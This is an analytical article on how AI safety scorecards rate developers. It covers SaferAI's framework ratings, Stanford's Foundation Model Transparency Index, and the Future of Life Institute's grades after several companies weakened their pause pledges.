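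A company can also have an honest reason to write "may". Nobody knows which safeguards will work on models that don't exist yet, and a company that commits too early may have to choose between following a bad plan and breaking its promise. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexibility can be pragmatic. On some criteria, they give credit for outside auditing in place of a firm public commitment, since an auditor can look at what the company actually does.

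The rule can also penalise candor. Anthropic promised roughly annual outside reviews but specified that they would cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". It got 75% for external audits, and SaferAI criticised the limit. G42's audits are also meant to verify compliance, yet G42 got 90%, partly because it promised to seek outside experts' advice on its assessments. Under a different criterion, SaferAI notes that G42 will seek this advice only "as deemed appropriate" and gives it 25%. The two criteria measure different things, so both scores may be reasonable. But a policy writer who compared the two frameworks might well conclude that it is better not to state what an audit will leave out.

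Some criteria reward statements that nobody could check. One such criterion is whether a company's leaders express a commitment to managing risk. xAI scored 50% on it, partly for writing that it "seriously considers safety and security" as it develops models, while Google DeepMind scored 10%. The reviewers for the AI Safety Index, by contrast, saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

Longer descriptions can also raise a score. Amazon scores highest on security measures, with 74% to Meta's 10%, because it provides nearly three pages of detail, including the encryption standards it uses. Amazon's security may be better, or Amazon may only have been more willing to describe it.

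### The peer ceiling

To show what companies could achieve, Stelling and colleagues calculate a "peer ceiling" by combining the highest score any company got on each criterion, using the usual weights. A company that adopted its peers' best clauses on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median and 20 points more than Anthropic. One passage in the paper puts the ceiling for risk analysis at 30% instead of 39%, which would lower the total by about two points.

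The researchers read the ceiling as a sign that better commitments are feasible. Once one company has published detailed thresholds or hired outside auditors, others can't easily call these steps impractical. The researchers find the largest gap in risk governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%. Companies could borrow risk committees and internal audits, long used in banking and nuclear power, but most have not. In risk analysis, even the best clauses combined score only 39%, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out the methods.

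But a developer with a median score could also nearly triple it, reaching the peer ceiling, by editing a document. If Google DeepMind copied the best governance clauses from its peers and changed nothing else, its governance score would rise from 12% to 75% and its overall score from 20% to about 36%, ahead of Anthropic. The same change would take Cohere from last place to a score of about 25%, just above third-placed G42.

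Some clauses would require a company that copied them to change more than its text, because they describe people and committees that must exist. G42 got 90% for a governance board that includes its general counsel and its head of technology risk, and Anthropic got 75% for having a "Responsible Scaling Officer". The company would have to appoint someone or lie in public, but it would not have to give a new board any real independence, since the researchers can't observe that from the text.

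Other clauses promise work that the developer does not have to do until later. NVIDIA got 75% on one criterion for committing to regular safety drills. Naver scored only 10% overall but got 90% on another criterion for promising to test its models every three months or whenever their performance increases sixfold.

For 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues consider the leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). They suggest that the leaders could learn from the others, and that companies further from the frontier can publish ambitious commitments more easily because they face less pressure to carry them out. If so, part of the ceiling comes from promises that no company has had to keep under commercial pressure. The ceiling also doesn't show that one company could keep all the best promises at once.

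However, there is little sign that companies are tailoring their frameworks to raise their scores. Two of the twelve, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their frameworks while the researchers were tracking them, and both made changes that lowered their scores. xAI published its new version in August 2025, a month after SaferAI released the ratings. It had replaced "would" with "may" throughout its commitments and dropped a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. Two revisions are not many, and xAI may have finished most of its draft before the ratings came out, but the changes suggest that these companies valued a better score less than the freedom to change their minds.

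The ceiling is the strongest evidence of what companies can do for clauses that create something outsiders can look for, such as an annual audit or a named officer. For other clauses, it measures what companies have been willing to write. It would be better evidence if someone checked whether the company behind each top-scoring clause had followed it. Stelling and colleagues propose comparing commitments with documented practice as further work.

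### Promises without quality

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the main weakness of their method is that it assesses whether a commitment is present but not how good it is. A company could define clear capability thresholds but set them too high to catch a dangerous model, or promise outside audits and then hire auditors who lack expertise or independence, and still score well. To detect these problems, raters would need internal documents and data on how well the safeguards work. The researchers also acknowledge that public assessment may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation.

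SaferAI chose to grade only safety frameworks. For its first ratings, in 2024, it had also read system cards and research papers. It stopped because companies differ greatly in how much they publish, which could favor the larger ones, and because a paper may describe something a company did once and then abandoned. For example, Anthropic described an open-ended search for unknown dangers in its models in 2022, but SaferAI doesn't know whether the practice continued and looks for it only in the framework. The narrower scope is fairer to small companies, but a company gets full credit for work it promises even if it never does it, and no credit for safety work its framework leaves out.

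SaferAI grades only text, but news coverage can hide this. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) correctly explained that SaferAI had reviewed documents, but the headline was about practices, and the article said that 100% meant a company had implemented its measures in an exemplary fashion. SaferAI's own scale encourages this reading. For example, it describes implementation at the 90% level as appearing "complete, robust, and mature", which nobody can establish from a policy alone.

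Raters could try to grade quality instead. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), by Alaga and colleagues, proposes seven criteria and six quality tiers from A to F. Alaga and colleagues warned that many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively, that scores might be inconsistent, and that the judgment required might limit how many people could credibly grade a framework.

A detailed checklist lets outsiders compare each score with the quoted clause and dispute it, but it also lets a company write its framework to satisfy the list item by item. An expert's overall judgment is harder to game, but it is also harder for outsiders to check for bias. The letter grades in the AI Safety Index are hard to check for bias too, even though reviewers base one domain on SaferAI's criteria.

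### SaferAI's part in writing G42's framework

SaferAI helped G42 write the framework that it later ranked third of twelve. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in two footnotes, one to the list of companies and one to the overall results. They don't describe what SaferAI contributed, and their account of the scoring process mentions no special arrangement for G42, such as having someone outside SaferAI score its framework.

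This is a conflict of interest even if everyone acted in good faith. Raters who helped draft a clause know its intended meaning and may read it more generously than a stranger. They also have reason to want their advice to look good. G42's third place depends on its governance score of 38%, second only to Anthropic's. It would rank fifth on the average of the other three dimensions, behind Meta and Google DeepMind.

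The conflict also affects the peer ceiling, which the researchers present as what the industry has shown to be achievable. G42 alone has the highest score on at least three criteria: its risk committee, its external audits and the level of security it requires for dangerous models. Some of the best practices that SaferAI urges other companies to copy may therefore be SaferAI's own. But if all 65 criteria counted equally, replacing these three scores with the next-best ones would lower the ceiling by only about 1.5 points.

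The arrangement can also be seen more favorably, since SaferAI wants companies to write better frameworks and helping G42 with its framework serves that goal. SaferAI also publishes its quotations and reasoning, so a skeptical reader can rescore G42, as the external audit criterion shows. G42's result is also weak evidence against the idea that high scores are easy to get, because the company had the raters' help and still scored only 24%, less than half the peer ceiling. However, SaferAI may have had little influence on the text, or G42 may have rejected the more demanding suggestions, which a company that wanted only the points would have had less reason to do.

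Readers can discount the score only if they see the disclosure, and someone who comes across G42's 24% in a table or a news story probably won't read the footnotes. SaferAI could have had outsiders score that one framework with little extra effort.

### Why raters disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind

SaferAI puts Meta (21%) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%). AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's site, also gave Google DeepMind 20% but put Meta well behind at 5%. The two scales are unrelated, so the matching 20% is a coincidence.

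Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference between SaferAI's ratings and others to scope. They say other raters use broader evidence, including safety research and model cards, and AI Lab Watch covered many safety practices beyond frameworks. A company that does little safety research but writes an explicit framework will do better with SaferAI than with other raters. Meta's framework is more explicit than Google DeepMind's in places. It describes the catastrophic outcomes the company wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud, and got 75% for stating how much risk the company would tolerate. Google DeepMind's got 10% because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms.

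The AI Safety Index allows a partial test of this explanation, because its reviewers grade frameworks separately from everything else. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute scored Google DeepMind 0.69 grade points above Meta overall, the difference between a C and a D+. On frameworks alone, Google DeepMind got a C and Meta a C-. Meta is therefore closer to Google DeepMind when only frameworks are graded, as Stelling and colleagues would predict, but it still scores lower. The comparison is rough, because Meta had published a fuller framework by then and the institute's reviewers can give SaferAI's criteria as much or as little weight as they like.

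The one-point gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings is too small to show which company has the better framework. If all 65 criteria counted equally, Google DeepMind could gain a full point by matching Anthropic's clause on external audits. Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable evaluators might disagree about whether a passage meets a checklist item, and a few such disagreements would be enough to reverse the companies' order.

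AI Lab Watch's scores need at least as much caution. Stein-Perlman himself doubted them, and they don't cover anything either company has done since he stopped maintaining the site in September 2025. A 15-point gap is less likely than a one-point gap to result from small differences of judgment, but it still depends on how one person weighed very different kinds of evidence.

Raters can disagree even more sharply about a single subject. For encouraging staff to report problems, SaferAI gave xAI 75% and OpenAI 25%. The AI Safety Index ranked the two in the opposite order for the quality of their whistleblowing policies, giving OpenAI 5.4 out of 10 and xAI 1.0. xAI promises in its framework to protect people who report breaches, including to government agencies. OpenAI's framework mentions a whistleblower policy but doesn't commit to protecting people from retaliation. The full policy is a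 separate public document, which SaferAI doesn't score. If that policy already forbids retaliation, OpenAI could raise its SaferAI score by copying the sentence into its framework.

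## Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index

A company can also earn credit for its whistleblowing policy in Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, but the indicator covers only whether the company discloses a policy, not how well the policy protects anyone. The index is designed to measure disclosure. It rates developers of foundation models, the large general models on which other products run, against 100 yes-or-no indicators. These cover the data, labor and computing power used to build a model (the "upstream" domain), the model itself, and its distribution and use ("downstream").

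In a reply to a reader of the newsletter AI Snake Oil, the researchers explained that all 100 indicators count equally, so a company's score is the number it satisfies. Releasing a model's weights therefore earns one point, the same as publishing terms of use. In *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) objected that the first edition defined transparency in a way that suits technology companies. In the version that EleutherAI, an open research group, published, they argued that the index really measures how well a company documents a commercial product.

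Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the average score rose from 37 to 58 and then fell to about 41. The last column below gives the average for the six companies that appear in every edition: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| Edition | Developers | Who compiled the information | Average | Highest score | Average of the same six |
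|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | the researchers | 37 | 54 | 36 |
| May 2024 | 14 | the companies | 58 | 85 | 54 |
| December 2025 | 13 | seven companies; the researchers for the other six | 41 | 95 | 43 |

No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Citations to Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) refer to the journal version of the 2025 edition.

### New disclosures in 2024

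For the first edition, the researchers searched the internet for information each company had published. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes the second edition, which kept the same indicators but asked companies to submit reports that could include information that had never been public. Fourteen of the 19 developers approached agreed, and each disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The new information added 14.2 points to the average score, about two-thirds of the 21-point rise between editions. The rest of the rise probably reflects a different set of developers, newer models and published information that the researchers had missed the first time.

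This is good evidence that an index can change what AI developers disclose, because much of the information came out through the index's own reports. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, responded most. Its score for the same model, Jurassic-2, rose from 25 to 75 points between the two editions on the same indicators. It also published its first model card for Jurassic-2 during the process. The researchers also scored OpenAI's GPT-4 in both editions, and OpenAI gained one point. Its only new disclosure was that it couldn't detect text from GPT-4 because it had withdrawn an inaccurate tool for detecting AI-written text.

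Some of the new information was useful because outsiders could check a company's figures against each other. Writer, which sells models to businesses, disclosed that it had trained its model on 1,024 chips for 74 days, using 812 megawatt-hours of electricity. Running that many chips for that long would come to about 1.8 million chip-hours, but the report gives 910,000, half that. The chips may have stood idle half the time, or someone may have made a mistake.

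The indicators on data labor, the work of people who write or label training data, are harder to judge. The average score on these seven indicators rose from 17% to 50%, largely because three developers said they had used no outside workers. Without those three the average is 36%, which implies that each of them got full marks. A developer could therefore score as well by truthfully saying it used no outside workers as by giving detailed answers about pay and conditions on all seven indicators. That statement does inform the public, but among the developers that did use outside workers, only Stability AI disclosed their wages.

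Developers could get credit for describing a model's capabilities without disclosing anything useful. The researchers gave a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one, and developers scored 89% on the group of indicators that includes this one. Wan and colleagues later acknowledged that earlier editions had rewarded disclosures that were not useful, and gave "text generation" as an example of a description too broad to help anyone. The researchers did reject some uninformative answers. AI21 Labs got no point on the indicator about who had created its training data, where it wrote that most internet users are wealthier, younger and male.

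Companies also tended to disclose what was easiest. Twelve of the fourteen described their models' risks, but only five reported evaluating their models for unintentional harm, and only four for intentional harm. Each company chose which of its models to submit, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that a company could have picked its most transparent model to raise its score. They don't report that any company did.

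### Why the average fell in 2025

The average score fell by 17 points, about 11 of them because the researchers rated a different set of developers. Five developers with an average score of 63 left the index after 2024, and four newcomers (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) averaged about 22. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell only from 55 to 49. Among those nine, IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while the other seven lost an average of 15.

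New indicators explain part of the remaining fall, though nobody can say how much. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were made by rewriting, merging or splitting earlier ones, and nine stayed the same. For capabilities, a company now had to list what it had specifically trained the model to do, and the average for that group of indicators dropped from 89% to 40%. Many of the new indicators covered subjects that companies had never had to address, such as how much people use a model. Other changes made points easier to earn. A company now had to name only its five largest sources of each kind of data instead of all of them. It could also earn a point by explaining that it lacked a figure and naming the supplier that had it.

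Some companies disclosed less than before. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the amount of computing used to train its model, its energy use (570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours) and its carbon emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of these and wrote instead that its computing suppliers had sustainability programs. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, although its report on Llama 2 had described which behaviors it restricted.

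In each of these cases the company was reporting on a newer model. AI21 Labs didn't erase its figures for Jurassic-2, but it didn't provide equivalent figures for the model that replaced it, so customers and researchers know less about the system in use.

The 2023 and 2024 averages are roughly comparable because the indicators and scoring standard stayed the same, though part of the rise comes from the new way of collecting information. The 2024 and 2025 averages are hardly comparable. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI announced the latest results under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), which is fair for several large companies, but a 17-point fall in the average is not enough to support the broader claim. Changes in a company's rank are better evidence, since all companies are scored on the same indicators within an edition. Meta fell from first among the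 six long-standing companies in 2023 to last in 2025, which harder questions alone would not explain.

Wan and colleagues expect the next edition to show more openness about training data, because the European Union's AI Act now requires developers to publish a summary of it. Higher scores on those indicators would therefore be weak evidence that the index had influenced developers.

### Companies that wrote their own reports

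In 2025, seven of the 23 companies the researchers contacted agreed to write a report, down from 14 of 19 the year before. Those seven averaged 54 points. The researchers wrote reports for six other companies, including Anthropic, and those six averaged 25.

Companies that wrote their own reports scored higher partly because more open companies are more willing to take part. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators that depend on something that has to be public, such as a change log or terms of use. Companies that had written their own reports satisfied 4.6 of the six on average, and the others 3.5. This gap is proportionally much narrower than the gap in total scores. Most of the difference in total scores therefore seems to come from information that the researchers couldn't find or that companies had not published before.

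Companies could also respond to their provisional scores, regardless of who had written the report. On average, they clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on about 19 indicators, and scores rose by nearly 10 points. Some of the information they disclosed bears directly on safety. An earlier study of 16 companies that had made voluntary commitments to the White House found that 11 had published nothing about how they protected their model weights from theft. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed their protections, and Wan and colleagues credit the index with prompting some of these disclosures. The two groups of companies differ, so comparing the figures doesn't show how large the index's effect was.

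IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Many of its answers contain real information, although almost all follow the format of the examples the researchers sent out, which makes them look like form-filling. For example, IBM disclosed that its Granite model cost about $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. Only IBM and Writer disclosed a cost.

IBM probably had more to gain and less to lose from openness than most developers. It sells mainly to businesses, as do the next two companies in the ranking, Writer and AI21 Labs, and it advertises its Granite model as one that businesses can trust. In 2024, some developers told the researchers they took part because customers asked about transparency. Google, by contrast, said that figures on computing power could help competitors work out its methods. Selling to businesses doesn't guarantee openness, though. Amazon also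 sells its models mainly to businesses and scored 39, and one company refused to take part because it thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a business supplier.

IBM, like Google, has a partnership with the Stanford institute that houses the index. The researchers disclose this and say it did not affect the results. They also publish the reports, so outsiders can check IBM's points one by one.

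### The large companies in the middle

Five companies in the 2025 index belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-backed nonprofit that works on AI safety: Anthropic (46), Google (41), Amazon (39), OpenAI (35) and Meta (31). Wan and colleagues place them in the exact middle of the ranking and suggest that large companies want to avoid a low rank but have no reason to lead. The five are not quite consecutive in the final scores, because DeepSeek, which is not a member, finished between OpenAI and Meta.

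Past scores give this explanation some support. The five companies' scores ranged from 12 to 54 points in 2023, from 41 to 60 in 2024 and from 31 to 46 in 2025. Amazon gained 29 points in 2024 after coming last in 2023, and Meta, which came first in 2023, lost 29 points in 2025.

But if these companies were trying to avoid low ranks, most of them failed in 2024, when Amazon was still second from last and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were all below average. They moved to the middle in 2025 even though their scores fell, partly because Mistral dropped from 55 to 18 and the newly added companies scored poorly. xAI, another prominent American developer, tied for last place and had not submitted a report. The cluster of Forum members leaves out Microsoft, which also belongs to the Forum but declined to take part in 2025, and the researchers did not score it.

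The five may also score alike because they have similar secrets and similar policy departments. They do worse than the other companies on upstream indicators, where copyright lawsuits and competition discourage disclosure, and slightly better on downstream ones, where many points come from usage policies that large companies write anyway. That could put them in the middle even if nobody at these companies cared about the ranking. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates its members' disclosures. They also conclude that a company's transparency depends mostly on how much it prioritizes transparency, which fits poorly with their idea of a shared incentive. The idea is plausible for Amazon and Meta, but the scores don't establish it for the other three.

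### Transparency and safety

A company earns a point for publishing its risk evaluation, whatever the results. IBM reported scores for seven kinds of harm, from 0.81 for leaking personal information to 0.87 for deception, on a scale where higher is better. Much worse results would presumably have earned the same point. A company can also get credit for a dangerously high risk threshold, as it can under SaferAI's criteria.

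The total score is not a good guide to how much a company discloses about safety. Only 15 of the indicators are categorized under risks or mitigations, which are the measures a developer takes against those risks. Writer's total score of 72 is more than twice OpenAI's, but Writer satisfied only nine of these 15 indicators, while OpenAI satisfied 12.

Transparency scores and safety grades tend to go together. Eight developers appear in both the 2025 transparency index and the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 safety index, and their order is similar in both, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. This similarity, like Anthropic's lead in the safety index, may reflect safer work, fuller publication or both. DeepSeek is the largest exception, ranking fourth of the eight on transparency but seventh on safety. It disclosed a good deal about how it built its model but earned no points for monitoring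 the model after release.

Outsiders can't judge safety without some of the information the index covers. No company in the 2025 index disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers can't tell whether a good result reflects ability or answers the model had already seen. Only four of the 13 companies published risk evaluations when they released their models, and only three reported how well their mitigations worked.

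Published figures may also be wrong. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), which proposes an automated way to score documentation, points out that the Stanford index relies on developers' cooperation and self-reported information. Companies can reduce this problem by publishing the code and prompts for their risk tests so that others can repeat them. Of the companies in the 2025 index, only IBM had done so.

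## The withdrawal of pause pledges and what it says about the power of grades

A pause pledge is a developer's commitment to stop training or releasing a model if it reaches set danger thresholds without adequate safeguards. The pledge barely constrains a developer until a model nears a threshold, and raters give credit for firm promises, so a company that badly wanted a high grade would be reluctant to give one up. Between February 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped theirs. These changes are one of the few available tests of whether developers value grades enough to game them.

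### The old and new wording

The Future of Life Institute set out the companies' earlier and later texts in the grading sheets for its July 2026 index.

| Company | Earlier text | Later text | Date of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | "we would put on hold further deployment or development" | a response "may involve" a hold; then no mention of one | February 2025; September 2025 |
| OpenAI | release only models that score "medium" or below after safeguards | halt development at the "Critical" level until safeguards are specified, but requirements may change if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | April 2025 |
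| Anthropic | "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if safety measures fall behind | delay only in two situations that depend on competitors | February 2026 |
| Meta | "Stop" at the critical threshold, "Do not release" at the high one | "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations" | April 2026 |

OpenAI kept the most of its pause pledge and still says it would halt development in some circumstances. It says it would loosen its requirements only if it acknowledged the change publicly, did not increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its safeguards more protective than a rival's. Google DeepMind kept the least, since its current framework contains no commitment to pause. Meta's new label for the high threshold matches how the company handled Muse Spark, which it judged high-risk without safeguards and released with them.

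Anthropic's two situations appear in an appendix to version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It will then delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, and it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. Version 3.0 set a demanding standard for "highly capable" models, which had to be able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

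Anthropic has since softened the retreat a little. In version 3.1, from April, it added that it may consider pausing in other cases too. It described these changes as mostly clarifications. In version 3.4, from July, it wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing". A promise to consider pausing is about as weak as the word "may", which SaferAI marks down.

The original pledge was also weaker than it looked. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund point to an escape clause in a footnote. The first version of the policy, from 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. From the second version on, it could do so if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund write that many people still took the pledge to be binding and that Anthropic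 did not correct them. If so, the company was credited for years with a firmer promise than it had made.

### The companies' reasons

Anthropic gave the fullest explanation. It argued that the risk to society depends on what all developers do, so if one company paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. When it announced the new policy, Anthropic (2026) added that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that American politics had turned against regulation, and that one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, the research organisation RAND has said that its highest level of security for model weights, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is not currently possible.

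According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor also reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. This is the closest Google DeepMind comes to giving a reason. OpenAI's reason is in its clause about rivals. The Index gives no explanation from Meta.

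Williams and Freund report that Anthropic also argued that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. The pledge could therefore have distorted the risk assessments it depended on, much as Campbell's law would predict.

Anthropic also says it rejected the option of keeping the old structure but defining the safeguards for its higher danger levels so loosely that compliance would be easy. It thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy. A company trying to protect its score would have found that option attractive, because SaferAI's method can detect that a commitment exists but not that it is too lax. Anthropic instead announced the change openly, which made it easy for critics and raters to criticize. This is decent evidence that it was not writing its policy mainly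 for the raters, although critics might have noticed lax definitions too.

### Grades before and after

The AI Safety Index has appeared three times since July 2025. The table gives each company's overall score, followed by its grade for Safety Frameworks.

| | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64, C | 2.67, C+ | 2.66, B- |
| OpenAI | 2.10, C | 2.31, C+ | 2.28, C+ |
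| Google DeepMind | 1.76, D+ | 2.08, C+ | 2.01, C |
| Meta | 1.06, D+ | 1.10, D+ | 1.32, C- |
| xAI | 1.23, D+ | 1.17, D+ | 0.65, D |
| Number of reviewers | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Number of indicators | 33 | 35 | 37 |

Anthropic and Meta weakened their pledges, and each got a better grade for its framework in the next edition. Google DeepMind removed the last mention of a pause in September 2025, and its grade rose from D+ to C+ in December. OpenAI made its change before the July 2025 edition, so these three editions include no earlier grade to compare.

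Small movements in these grades mean little, because the panel keeps changing. Only four of the six reviewers from July 2025 were still on it a year later. The evidence changed too. SaferAI analyzed the frameworks for the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 edition, but by 2026 the institute's staff were compiling the evidence, using SaferAI's indicators and some of its material. Grades moved even when a company's framework stayed the same. OpenAI's rose from C to C+ over the three editions, and xAI's fell from D+ to D between December 2025 and July 2026. The one-step rises at Anthropic and Meta are no larger than these changes.

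Google DeepMind's three-step rise is harder to explain as noise. Its new framework covered more risks, including harmful manipulation, and the panel may have given that more weight than the missing pause pledge. SaferAI, by contrast, lowered some of the company's scores for the same revision.

The safest reading is that the retreat did not visibly hurt any company's grade much. Anthropic might have got a B or better if it had kept its old pledge alongside its new documents. Google DeepMind may have been marked down later, since its grade slipped from C+ to C in July 2026, when reviewers complained that it had voided its earlier commitments.

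The reviewers were much harsher in their comments than in their grades. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute included the old and new pause wording in the grading sheet for another domain, Existential Safety, but no grade fell there either. Anthropic and OpenAI each rose from D to D+, Google DeepMind stayed at D, and Meta stayed at F.

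Even if reviewers had marked Anthropic's framework down by a full letter, the company's overall score would have dropped by only about 0.17, to 2.49, and it would have kept its C+ and first place. The press coverage was a stronger penalty, since Axios put the weakened pledges in its headline. A company worried about the Index might reasonably have feared that coverage more than the grade.

### Whether fuller documents make up for weaker promises

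Reviewers had reasons to raise Anthropic's grade. Version 3.0 introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which is a public list of safety goals, and Risk Reports, which the company must publish every three to six months. The reports cover some models that only staff can use, and Anthropic must explain in them why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. Williams and Freund know of no other frontier developer that explains such decisions in a structured way. They also note that Anthropic weakened only its promises about future safeguards, not any safeguard already in place. For example, it now recommends that the whole industry protect model weights against state-level theft, instead of promising to do so alone.

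Their first reaction to the new policy was negative, but they became more positive as they studied it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to maintain a pledge the company would not honor. On this view, a rater should not penalize Anthropic heavily for the change, because the old pledge was a weaker commitment than its wording suggested.

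However, a pause would have stopped a dangerous model, or at least shown that the company believed its own warnings enough to act on them at its own expense. Under the new policy, Anthropic could report that the risks across the industry were unacceptably high and carry on. Williams and Freund doubt that such a report would provoke the same public reaction as a pause.

Anthropic also sets the roadmap's goals itself and judges whether it has met them. The policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has also been able to request a review.

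The new documents probably make Anthropic easier to hold to account for what it is doing now. But they are a poor substitute for a limit on what it may do later, and an average grade hides the fact that Anthropic gave up one for the other. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the reports. Meta partly fits this concern, since it removed its "Stop" trigger six weeks after Anthropic's change but also committed to publishing a report on its risk assessments and safeguards with each major release.

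### Commitments that companies did not keep

Companies have also broken promises without withdrawing them. xAI published the model card for Grok 4 in August 2025, a month after releasing the model. The delay did not obviously lower xAI's grades in the Index. Its grade for Risk Assessment rose from an F in July to a D in December 2025, because it had by then disclosed more about its testing. In the December edition, the Future of Life Institute did advise xAI to allow more testing before release than it had for Grok 4.

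By June 2026, Z.ai still had not published the framework it promised at the Seoul summit, although the institute had recommended this in July 2025 as a fairly easy way to raise the company's score.

A company can also change a commitment just before it has to meet it. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its "ASL-3" security standard, the protections it had promised for models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons, to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It put the protections into effect the same month. Anthropic argued that theft by a few employees hardly affected this kind of risk, which depends on many people having access to an unguarded model. That may well be right, but a rater who checked only whether Anthropic had met its standard would not see that the standard had changed.

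The widest check of whether AI companies kept their promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani. They turned eight commitments companies made to the White House in 2023 into a scoring rubric, then graded 16 companies on their publicly disclosed behavior. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%.

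These scores show that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has kept its word, which also limits what a company risks by breaking it. They do not show that companies broke their promises half the time, because a company that kept a promise without saying so got no credit.

### SB 53 and the case for cautious wording

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover certain subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards and internal governance, but the company has considerable freedom over how much to promise. The law's fines are for breaking the framework, so a company can lower its risk of a fine by promising less. It may also weaken its framework later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

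Scorecards create the opposite incentive by rewarding firm commitments. Suppose a company is deciding whether to write that it "will" or "may" commission an outside audit every year. A strong audit clause would add roughly one percentage point to its overall SaferAI score, but it would also expose the company to a fine if it skipped the audit. A company that intends to hold the audit has little to fear, but one with doubts would be giving up legal safety for a gain that few readers would notice. The maximum fine of $1 million is small for a frontier developer, though an official finding that it had broken its own safety rules might do more damage.

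California's SB 53 cannot explain most of the retreat. Google DeepMind changed "would" to "may" and OpenAI added its clause about rivals months before the state enacted the law in September 2025. Only Anthropic and Meta made their changes after it took effect, and Anthropic had supported the bill. The law may also have improved some documents. The Future of Life Institute notes that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, so raters may have credited companies for work that legislators had prompted.

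Anthropic has dealt with the two pressures by writing two documents. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, first published in December 2025, addresses legal requirements, while the Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. They differ in substance:

| | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in view | includes more than 50 deaths in one incident, or $1 billion of damage | the most extreme, such as threats to human survival |
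| Hacking and harmful manipulation | covered | not covered |
| Models | mainly those released outside the company | released models and some internal ones |
| Risk Reports, roadmap and outside review | not its purpose | covered |

Anthropic says it keeps its voluntary policy separate from its legal framework so that the policy can stay focused on the worst risks. The separation may also allow Anthropic to break a promise in the policy without breaching the framework, though it is uncertain how a court would treat the two documents.

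The institute gives its reviewers both documents and asks for a single grade, so Anthropic can get credit for the numerical definition of harm in one and the outside reviews in the other. This gives the fullest picture of the company's plans, but readers cannot tell how much of the B- depends on promises that the state can enforce. Grading only the compliance framework would solve that problem, but it would ignore the Risk Reports and give companies no reason to promise more than the law requires. Grading only the voluntary policy would reward the promises that companies can break with the least consequence. Two separate grades seem best, since companies would still get credit for voluntary promises and readers would know which promises are legally enforceable.

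### What companies did with the institute's advice

The institute tells companies what would improve their scores, so its recommendations offer a second test of the power of grades. In July 2025 it urged Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to publish their full whistleblowing policies. For a company that already has a policy, this is about as easy as a recommendation can be to follow. A year later, only Anthropic of the four had done so. OpenAI had published its policy earlier, but only after reporters revealed its highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses.

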